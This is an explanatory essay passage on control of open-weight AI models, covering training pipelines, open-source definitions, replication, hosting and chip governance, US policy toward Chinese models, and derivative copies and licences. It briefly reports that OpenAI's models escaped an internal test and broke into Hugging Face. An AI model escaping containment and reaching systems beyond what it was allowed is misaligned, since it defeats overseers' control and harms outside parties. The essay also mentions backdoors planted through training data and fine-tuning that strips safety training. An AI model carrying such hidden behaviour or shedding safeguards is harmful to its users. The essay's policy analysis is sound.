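The timetable also shows why a written recipe is not quite enough. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9. In the first step of post-training, the team ran four versions at once with different learning rates (how much each example changes the weights), then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. Unstable machines stretched the next step over several days and added at least a day to the reinforcement-learning step. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of reinforcement learning is not yet developed enough to predict good settings,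 so the team has to find them by experiment for each base model. Anyone applying Ai2's recipe to a different base model would have to repeat those experiments, and would finish faster with people who had done them before.

Ai2 itself still wants such people. It says that Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, later returned to the institute as the team's research lead. One appointment is weak evidence, but it fits the finding by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that part of a developer's know-how exists in people's memories.

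### Are weights enough to modify a model?

Programmers have argued over a version of this problem for decades. A company can give away a finished program while withholding its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Users can then run the program but can hardly change it. The free software movement insisted that users should get the program in the form its makers would prefer for editing. That form is much less obvious for an AI model.

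The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1999, published an equivalent for AI in October 2024. It says people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not always have to supply the data itself.

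The Open Source Initiative (OSI) thus rejects the idea that weights alone are enough. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers testing the definition passed Ai2's first OLMo but failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral for missing components, restrictive legal terms or both. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports that at least 20 organisations, including Mozilla, endorsed the definition. The dispute was mostly about whether the OSI had required too little.

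#### The case for requiring the data

The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", since the data is how the developer programs the model. A definition of open source AI that permits secret training data therefore makes no sense to him.

Kühn (2024), a longtime campaigner for software freedom, argues in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public can't reproduce a system without its training data. He complains that the OSI gave up on requiring the data because it wanted a definition that some existing systems could meet. But he is less certain than Schneier about the right answer. He considers free and public training data ideal, doubts that it is the only acceptable arrangement, and expects the question to take at least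 a decade to settle.

The most practical argument came from Debian, a volunteer project that makes a widely used free operating system, when its members were deciding which models to include. In a message to Debian's mailing list (2025), one developer accepted that weights are enough for some modifications but not all, and was particularly worried about tampering. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a hidden response to certain prompts, and a company might train its model to praise its own products. If the data were available, others could at least search it for the cause and, for a small model, rebuild without it. Inferring the tampering from the model's behaviour, as they would have to with only the weights, is far harder.

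#### The case against requiring it

The OSI replies that data and source code have different roles. Programmers write source code line by line and can rebuild the same program from it, whereas even a model's creators can't reliably repeat a training run. When the OSI asked volunteers what they needed to modify a system, they ranked training and data-processing code above the data itself. The law also limits what developers can release. Hospitals can't publish patient records, and some places let developers train on material they may not pass on. The OSI fears that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Under its own rule, a hospital could take a published model, the training code and a description of the confidential records, and assemble a similar dataset from its own patients.

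Some Debian developers wanted to require less than the OSI. Another participant on the list (2025) argued that the practical ability to modify a model should be enough, and gave the example of a spam filter. It has to be trained on real emails, which the senders will never license for publication, so if Debian required the training data, no good spam filter could count as free software. A reader of the technology site LWN (2024) similarly thought that, for most people, a language model's weights are the preferred form for modification.

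Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a proposal to declare models without their original training data or program incompatible with the project's guidelines. The proposer later withdrew it, and Debian did not settle the question.

Much of this disagreement can be resolved by specifying what change a person wants to make. A company that wants a model to answer in its house style needs the weights and some examples, and would have little use for trillions of tokens of web text. Someone who wants to find out why a model recommends a certain product, or to remove the influence of particular documents with any confidence, needs the data and usually the means to retrain. Ai2 needed both the weights and the data for Olmo 3.1, because it trained existing weights further on its own problems. People usually start from the weights when altering a model, but their access to the data and code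 determines how early in its development they can make changes.

Data alone wouldn't determine who has control either, because nearly everyone who received the 9 trillion tokens behind Olmo 3 would lack the chips to train on them. But publishing the data does let a university or a company with moderate funds investigate a model in ways that otherwise only its developer can. GeekWire reports that Ai2 provides a tool, OlmoTrace, for tracing a model's reasoning back to the training data.

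### Meta's changes of course

Meta built its Llama models into the best-known open-weight family, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, compared its open-weight strategy to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers and phones. A Lawfare article on the comparison called it plausible that there would in future be no meaningful gap in capability between open and closed models, but only if companies such as Meta kept publishing their best work.

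In April 2026 Meta instead launched Muse Spark, a closed model and its first under Alexandr Wang, Axios reported. In August it partly opened this newest line of models by releasing Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download, according to the Hindustan Times.

Muse Spark's launch did not affect the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded. Users could keep running and fine-tuning these copies under the existing licence, so a business with a working Llama product had no immediate reason to change anything.

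Llama's users lost a dependable successor. They couldn't fork Llama the way Linux developers can fork a project when they disagree with its direction, because Meta had kept the training data and the pipeline. Voss gives the same reason in Mistral's case. Llama's users could improve the old weights, switch to another developer's model, or wait for Meta to change its mind.

Companies that had built on Llama got new weights with Muse Glimmer, but Meta chose the release date and terms. Their fine-tuning changed Llama's weights and doesn't carry over to a different model, so they have to repeat it, although they can reuse their training examples and tests.

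This example covers one company over a few months, and rival open models reduced the loss. Still, it shows that the power to alter a model is different from the power to produce its successor. People tended to treat the two as the same while Meta was publishing models regularly.

Publishing weights may also make the next model harder to fund. Ball has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market, which reports the remark, doubts this. ChinaTalk says that Chinese developers gave up revenue by publishing but gained users worldwide and a recognised brand. If Ball is right, a developer that keeps publishing its best models weakens the pipeline that produces them. The Chinese companies' experience suggests that some developers think the trade is worthwhile, at least while they are trying to catch up.

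### Can someone else rebuild the pipeline?

Even if the pipeline matters more than the weights, a developer may not be able to keep the pipeline secret. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and every competitor learns from a product's launch that such a product can be built.

The best-documented example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem before answering, and gave it more computing time for harder ones. Competitors could see the results and knew the general idea, but they did not have the detailed method. DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, R1, four months later, in January 2025. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, practically every other frontier company had replicated the approach. Competitors therefore needed between four and ten months to reproduce a major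 method they knew only in outline.

Comparisons of whole models give similar figures. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the centre placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered release system, says more loosely that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in "only a few months".

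These figures measure how soon a rival gets similar results, which can differ from how soon it reproduces a method. A Chinese company may have caught up partly by distilling American models, or by using a different technique altogether. The comparisons also leave out companies that read the same papers, hired some of the same people and failed, so the typical newcomer probably takes longer than these figures suggest.

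The developers that caught up, DeepSeek, Google and Z.ai, already had researchers, data and large numbers of chips. A paper or a new recruit could save them months of experiments, but would be of little use to an organisation with none of these resources. Rapid imitation is therefore good evidence that no single developer has a monopoly, but it does little to show that pipelines are unimportant, because each of these rivals needed one to imitate anything.

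This weakens the case for a government to supervise only a few domestic developers. If a method spreads in four to ten months, rules about what those developers may train will affect companies abroad only briefly, unless the foreign companies lack something they can't get from papers or new hires, such as chips. A lead of that length can still be valuable to a developer that keeps improving its models. Within months of releasing the full-size o1, OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, which matched it in mathematics and coding.

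## The case that control lies with whoever hosts and runs the model

The rivals that reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method already had many chips. On the third view, that control lies in hosting and hardware, machines still matter after a model is finished.

Supporters of this view disagree about where to intervene. Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* that open weights "unbundle control" among the developer, the repository that distributes the file, the company that builds a product on it, and the user. In his example of a coding agent, a program that lets a model act on a computer, the model can write a database command, but whether it runs depends on the permissions people have given the agent. Kristian Stout, writing for Truth on the Market, thinks that firms providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", those who can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. He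 is skeptical of chip restrictions, whereas Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants to build safeguards into the chips themselves.

The same weights can also do more for a host with more computing power, because the model can try a problem many times or reason at greater length. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computing when it runs. The figures are illustrative, but if the suggestion is right, a rule based only on training will miss some capable systems.

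Moonshot evidently thinks hosting matters too. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company let anyone download Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, but that the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Revenue from Moonshot's own paid service has reportedly tripled since the release.

### The hardware a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Its weights take up:

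gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. At 4 bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a host would need at least ten to hold the weights alone. The table gives the same calculation for other precisions and smaller models.

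| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB, 40 chips | 2.8 TB, 20 chips | 1.4 TB, 10 chips |
| 120 billion | 240 GB, 2 chips | 120 GB, 1 chip | 60 GB, 1 chip |
| 8 billion | 16 GB, 1 chip | 8 GB, a good laptop | 4 GB, an ordinary laptop |

Ten chips would leave only 10 gigabytes of working memory for the text of users' conversations and other data, which is too little for a practical service. Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, so a host would probably use two servers. Even if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the host must keep the rest available because the selection changes with each token. A user could keep part of the file on disk, but the model would then run very slowly.

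Few individuals own 16 such chips, but renting them is not expensive. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues used to estimate the cost of Olmo 3, the chips cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 for a year of continuous use. A criminal group could pay for the year and a hobbyist for an afternoon. Most people would therefore have to rent from a cloud company, which can ask who they are and refuse to serve them.

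Countries face a similar limit. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cited by Gomes, found in 2024 that only 39 countries had public cloud regions and only 30 had regions with GPUs. Sharma reports that in 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day amid US pressure. Nobody could have taken the weights away from Malaysia, but the project also depended on foreign chips.

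This argument fails for small models. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits runs on a laptop, so no cloud company can check the user or keep a log. Gomes points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run quantised models on home computers, and to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which included small models with official instructions for using them. Even a 32-billion-parameter model, like the distilled one that nearly matched DeepSeek R1 in mathematics, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits. How much hosts can control therefore depends on whether the abilities that worry governments need a large model, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology, for example.

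### Why chips are easier to govern than files

The standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They give four reasons:

- Hardware is detectable. Large-scale training or serving often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
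- It is excludable, because a seller can keep a physical chip from a buyer. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.
- It is quantifiable, so officials can measure computing power and check what companies report.
- Its supply is concentrated. A handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of the chips and the making of the lithography machines that print them.

A government could use these properties to see who is doing what, for instance through an international register of chips or compulsory reports from cloud companies. It could also steer computing power towards beneficial projects. It might enforce rules by limiting how many chips can work together, or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The paper's 19 authors disagree widely about which of these measures are desirable.

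Their reasons apply best to very large installations, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. A private copy of Kimi K3 running on two servers needs far less hardware than the clusters of thousands of chips they have in mind. Hardware controls therefore work better on a company serving millions of people than on a small group with a narrow and dangerous purpose, which is the kind of group that stolen or published weights help most.

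An appendix to the paper compares computing power to uranium. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues instead that AI is becoming "less like uranium and more like malware". Both comparisons have some merit, because the first is about chips and the second is about models.

#### Cheaper computing and smuggled chips

Any limit based on hardware weakens as running models gets cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Such falls come partly from smaller models that do the same work, so an ability that needs two servers now may fit on one chip within a few years. Gomes notes that the cost of running trained models has fallen most steeply, while training remains expensive. This counts against the hosting view, because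 chips limit who can produce a successor for longer than they limit who can run an existing model.

Excluding buyers has also proved harder in practice than in theory. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. Enforcement can also be slow. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024 over possible export violations, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until November 2026, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

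#### Renting computers abroad

A company can also use chips without importing them. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The White House has accused Moonshot of accessing export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

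The United States tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already doing so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, which officials will grant or refuse case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Exporters now also need licences to ship high-end chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but American companies' own data centres there are exempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. This should leave more of the region's hosting to companies that Washington can supervise directly.

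The Business Times' source said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then slip to the middle of 2027. The company is looking for computers to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. These estimates come from one person, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The estimates also concern training, and people who have downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it. The rule therefore supports the hardware part of the third view mainly as evidence that a developer's pipeline depends on machines it doesn't own.

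### Checking customers and watching use

If most people have to rent the machines, governments could make cloud companies check their customers, as banks do. Ansari credits Egan and Heim with proposing this for advanced AI development. Heim and other colleagues later suggested that cloud companies could also keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce rules.

Customer checks suit training, where a few large, identifiable customers book chips for weeks. They suit ordinary use less well because a host receives enormous numbers of short requests, many from other programs, and Ansari finds that nobody has worked out how the checks would operate there. Reading individual requests also intrudes on privacy much more than recording who rented a cluster. November's rule introduces a limited version of customer checks, since a data centre operator can hardly comply without finding out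 where its customer is headquartered.

Providers of hosted models already monitor how their models are used. Stout notes that a provider sees new accounts, payments, attempts to hide a location and patterns in users' questions long before any regulator could. There is some evidence that this monitoring works. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, far more than it reported in February. An unnamed source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.ai. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards affect post-training for smaller releases, whereas limits on rented computing affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

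Ansari tried to assess all the tools for governing models in use, from monitoring to enforcement. Of the 20 he lists, 15 rest on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But he counts a tool as deployable if the basic technology exists, even if it falls short of what a regulator would need. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

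Providers can also be careless. In 2024 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model. They needed as few as ten examples and spent less than $0.20, according to Gomes. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Stout argues that laboratories should therefore improve their own security before asking for limits on open models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. A provider's filters can therefore block defenders as well as attackers.

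Gomes would build some of the checks into the chips instead of leaving them to the provider, using chips that can prove what they are running and that limit unverified work. This would help with large jobs, but the chips already in use would remain a problem for years. Fine-tuning that removes safeguards also takes so little computing power that only an extremely low limit would catch it.

Buytaert also wants repositories to have duties, since they decide what to display about a model's origin and which security checks to run on uploaded files. He would make them responsible for provenance and file integrity, and make product builders responsible for permissions. He compares this to road safety, where separate rules apply to carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol. Accurate labels would help an honest company avoid a tampered model, but they would do little to stop someone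 who wants a model without safeguards and knows where to find one.

### Washington and the hosts of Chinese models

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. The company says it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The US government can't take Qwen out of circulation, but it could put pressure on the company that hosts it for Airbnb.

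In 2025, the Trump administration considered a draft idea for an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). This might have amounted to a ban, because a host without the training data has no reliable way to rule out hidden behaviour in the weights. Depending on how officials defined hosting, the order might also have covered repositories, which store files without running them. Officials who wanted to avoid regulation stopped the order, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 revived interest in it.

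| Measure | Who would have to comply | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | US hosts | Officials dropped it in 2025 and discussed it again in July 2026 without issuing an order |
| Ban on dealing with Chinese makers of open models | US cloud companies | Senior officials debated it in summer 2026, then shelved it for the time being |
| Entity List designation | Companies supplying controlled US technology to the developer | A government panel approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration had held back as of June 2026 |
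| Financial sanctions | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with the developer | The Treasury secretary threatened them in July 2026; none had followed by November |
| Safety tests before release | Developers who volunteer | The White House exempted open-weight models in August 2026 |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models in use | US companies that use them | Officials were discussing it in November 2026 |
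| Removal of DeepSeek's models | The Pentagon | Congress ordered it in December 2025 |

The account of the cloud ban comes from the New York Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, attributes the delay in blacklisting DeepSeek to US officials wanting to avoid friction with Beijing. The August exemption came at a private White House meeting, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the testing programme relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek.

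Only the Pentagon measure became law. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on these models works through the government's own purchasing, and that a ban on downloads may not be lawful. Stout explains that an Entity List designation restricts exports to the listed company but does not stop an American from downloading its published model. Export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and the main sanctions statute exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects measures aimed at services and transactions to survive in court more often. This is one of the better arguments for the hosting view, since a government can use only the powers its courts allow.

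#### The industry letter

The 24 July letter defending open weights was partly a response to these proposals. AsiaOne reported about two dozen signatories on the first day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft later reported more than 270. The signatories include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as smaller companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI whose business is serving open models. Many of these companies would have been liable as hosts under the proposals.

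Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It asks the government to address unlawful copying with targeted legal and commercial measures, not broad restrictions. OpenAI later signed the text, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

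After the protests, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to the same newspaper. The letter probably contributed, but President Trump was also preparing for Xi Jinping's visit in September, and industry officials had not expected tough measures before then. Softer pressure continued, with two House committee chairmen writing to Airbnb and other companies about their use of Chinese models. Meanwhile, the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese, and a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

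Even some who favour pressure on Chinese models would limit how much of it falls on hosts. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the government could create enough regulatory risk to make regulated businesses back off. But The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes his warning that if the government scared the largest cloud companies away from serving Chinese models, startups would turn to "sketchier providers". Customers of an open model, unlike those of a closed one, can move to another host without the model owner's agreement, so strict rules for reputable hosts may send the most worrying customers to companies that keep no records.

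## How weights are copied, altered and released again

Customers of an open model can change hosts because every host can hold the same file, and the file is quick to copy. A line that carries one gigabit per second can transfer Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of 4-bit weights in about 3.1 hours. If everyone with a copy passed it to one new person every 3.1 hours, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, or about 31 hours. File-sharing networks can be faster because people start passing on pieces before they have the whole file.

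Many people use an open model only in a version that others have copied, shrunk, retrained, hosted and sometimes renamed. The developer loses some control at each step.

| Step | Who acts | What happens to the file | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to a repository | The developer | Nothing | Most of the power to exclude users |
| Mirroring | Other repositories, cloud companies, private users | Nothing; the copies are identical | The power to withdraw the model |
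| Quantisation | Volunteers and small firms | Each weight takes fewer bits | The practical barrier of expensive hardware |
| Fine-tuning and merging | Companies, researchers, hobbyists | Weights change, or a small extra file modifies them | The sole power to alter the model |
| Hosting by others | Cloud and AI hosting companies | Usually nothing, or quantisation | Sole control of the service, and sight of how people use it |
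| Sale under another name | A company with its own product | Often more training | Public credit, unless the seller gives it |

### From upload to resale

A developer normally starts by uploading the weights to Hugging Face with a licence and a model card. Some developers gate their models, making people accept conditions or give their details before downloading. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the site's full download history and found that gated models, such as Meta's Llama, made up more than 3.6 per cent of downloads. But the gate covers only the developer's own page, so anyone who finds a copy that an approved user has uploaded elsewhere can skip it.

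The developer can withdraw the model only until somebody else downloads it. After that, copies appear on other repositories, such as ModelScope, and on company servers. A mirror is an exact copy, which anyone can confirm by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file does. Cloud companies often keep their own copy, so a model with thousands of users may be counted as one download.

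Volunteers then make smaller versions. In the simplest kind of quantisation, they choose a step size s and replace each weight w with a whole number:

q = w / s, rounded to the nearest whole number

With a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7, and the computer reads it back as 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. Four bits can hold only 16 whole numbers, so almost every weight is slightly off. Nobody can recover 0.137 from the 7. The smaller file also has a different checksum, so a checksum search for exact copies of the original will not find it.

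People now often download open models in this repackaged form. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that specialise in repackaging, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Among the most downloaded models, quantised models' share of downloads rose from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025.

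Someone who wants the model to behave differently can fine-tune all the weights, but it is cheaper to train an adapter, a small file of corrections. In the common method, called LoRA, the original table of weights W stays fixed and the computer adds the product of two much thinner tables:

new W = W + B × A

A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. If the adapter's two tables, B and A, are 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, they have 131,072 entries together, less than 1 per cent as many. The adapter works only with the original model, but it contains none of the original weights, so a person can share it without sharing the developer's file.

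Merging combines existing models. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same model, for example counting one version at 60 per cent and the other at 40 per cent. A merged model has at least two parent models, which may have different licences.

Such changes can remove safeguards as well as add skills. The developer is not involved and may never learn of them, even when another company offers the altered model as a hosted service.

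### Kimi inside Cursor

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is an example of the last step in the table, sale under another name. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users soon spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which confirmed the connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who investigated the model.

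The strongest clue was a model identifier in the software's settings that included "kimi-k2p5". A more careful company could have changed that name. Outsiders would then have had only Composer's answers to examine, because customers can reach it only through Cursor's own product.

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the base model, which came from Moonshot, and far more than a light fine-tune would. The Decoder describes the quarter as a share of pretraining, which would make the comparison narrower. Cursor was able to pay for training on this scale but still chose to begin with another company's weights.

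Cursor seems to have had permission to use the weights, since it had a commercial licence through Fireworks, the company that hosted the model for it. But Kimi K2.5's own licence requires large products to display the model's name prominently. One threshold is $20 million in monthly revenue, and Cursor was well above it. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi a mistake.

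The disclosure may have surprised Cursor's customers more than people who follow open models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) had already described Cursor's earlier Composer as a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese model. Cursor then used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company trained the weights further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its tool. Cursor has published the general method but not the added data, so Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could not easily reproduce Cursor's improvements.

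### Counting the copies

Nobody can count every copy of an open model, but Hugging Face's public records give some idea of the spread. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models on the site and built family trees by using uploaders' labels to link each derivative to its parent.

The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 is one of the smaller examples, with 147 models over five generations. The base model had 18 direct derivatives, 13 of them quantised and five fine-tuned. Only two of the fine-tuned models had derivatives of their own, but one of those had many. Some other families run to nearly 40 generations. At that depth, the person uploading a model has probably never had any contact with the original developer.

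The counts for Alibaba's Qwen are much larger and vary with the definition of a derivative. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or more than 200,000 when every model tagged Qwen is included. In its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, the count was 151,448, growing by about 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

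The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that Hugging Face's figure is about half of Alibaba's. Alibaba may be using a looser definition or counting models on other sites. Hugging Face's figure is still 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models and well above Google's 82,506.

Many of these derivatives are only repackaged copies or abandoned experiments. Lambert and Brand (2026) tried to exclude those in *The ATOM Report*. They started from about 1,500 major language models, counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, and left out versions converted for home computers. From May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen was the base for 40 per cent or more of the remaining new derivatives, reaching 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share had peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and fell to 11 per cent.

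#### Which countries the models come from

Longpre and colleagues measured downloads instead of derivatives. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. For models created in the last year of that period, China led for the first time, with its developers accounting for 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers for 15.8 per cent.

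These shares reflect where uploaders are based, not where users are. Most downloads are not assigned to any country, since unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8 per cent and international or online groups for another 23.8 per cent. Many of these uploaders repackage other developers' models. If lmstudio-community quantises a Qwen model, downloads of that version count towards an online group, not China. The national figures therefore probably understate how often people download weights trained by Chinese or American companies.

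That may partly explain why Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over roughly the past year, according to Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand, who track only the major language models, find a larger Chinese lead, with 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026 against 723 million for American models.

All of these numbers are rough. Hugging Face counts almost any web request to a model's files as a download, so an automatic test that fetches a small model every night can look like hundreds of users. Longpre and colleagues cite widely used software that keeps downloading an old Meta model for its own tests, although few people still use the model for anything else. Download counts can also understate use, as when a bank downloads a model once and serves its whole staff from that copy.

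The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million, which takes up less than a gigabyte at 16 bits. Most downloads are therefore of models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and the large models that worry governments most make up a small share.

### What happens to the licence

A developer that has published its weights can still set terms for their use, but those terms only work if people who share the model pass them on. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

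Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative and found that the derivative had a different licence in 15 per cent of them, or nearly 48,000 cases. Most of the changes were from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. People who relicensed Gemma derivatives most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences with no comparable limits on use. Relicensing also removed a ban on commercial use from some models.

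Some licences let people add their own terms, so a change in terms isn't always a breach. But an uploader generally can't grant rights that the original developer withheld, so a business that relies on the licence listed for a derivative model may unknowingly breach the original model's licence.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action, but carelessness seems at least as likely in many cases. They also found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". People who let software write a model's description may also give little thought to its licence.

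Thin documentation also weakens control by making it harder to warn users about dangerous faults in a base model. The developer can correct its own page and warn the users it knows about, but someone using a fourth-generation derivative with a two-line description may not realise that the warning applies. Training data is harder to check as well, because developers are disclosing less of it. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and about 39 per cent in 2025.

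Large companies are easier to hold to a licence than anonymous uploaders, and Cursor acknowledged Kimi within days of being asked.

### Two releases that the owners did not choose

RAND's count of leaked models included one from Meta and, less certainly, one from Mistral. Both leaks are publicly well documented, and neither seems to have involved breaking into the developer's computers.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use and decided on applications case by case. About a week later, someone on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights. In a torrent, everyone who has the file supplies pieces of it to others. The weights presumably came from an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

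Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights that users had uploaded. It also sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a program that downloaded the weights. Both sites complied, but the torrent continued because no central site hosted it.

By then people were already adapting the model. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. That project later produced the GGUF format, which many people now use for quantised models at home. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the leak had happened. A month later Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that let most businesses use it for free. The leak may have influenced that decision, or Meta may have been planning it anyway.

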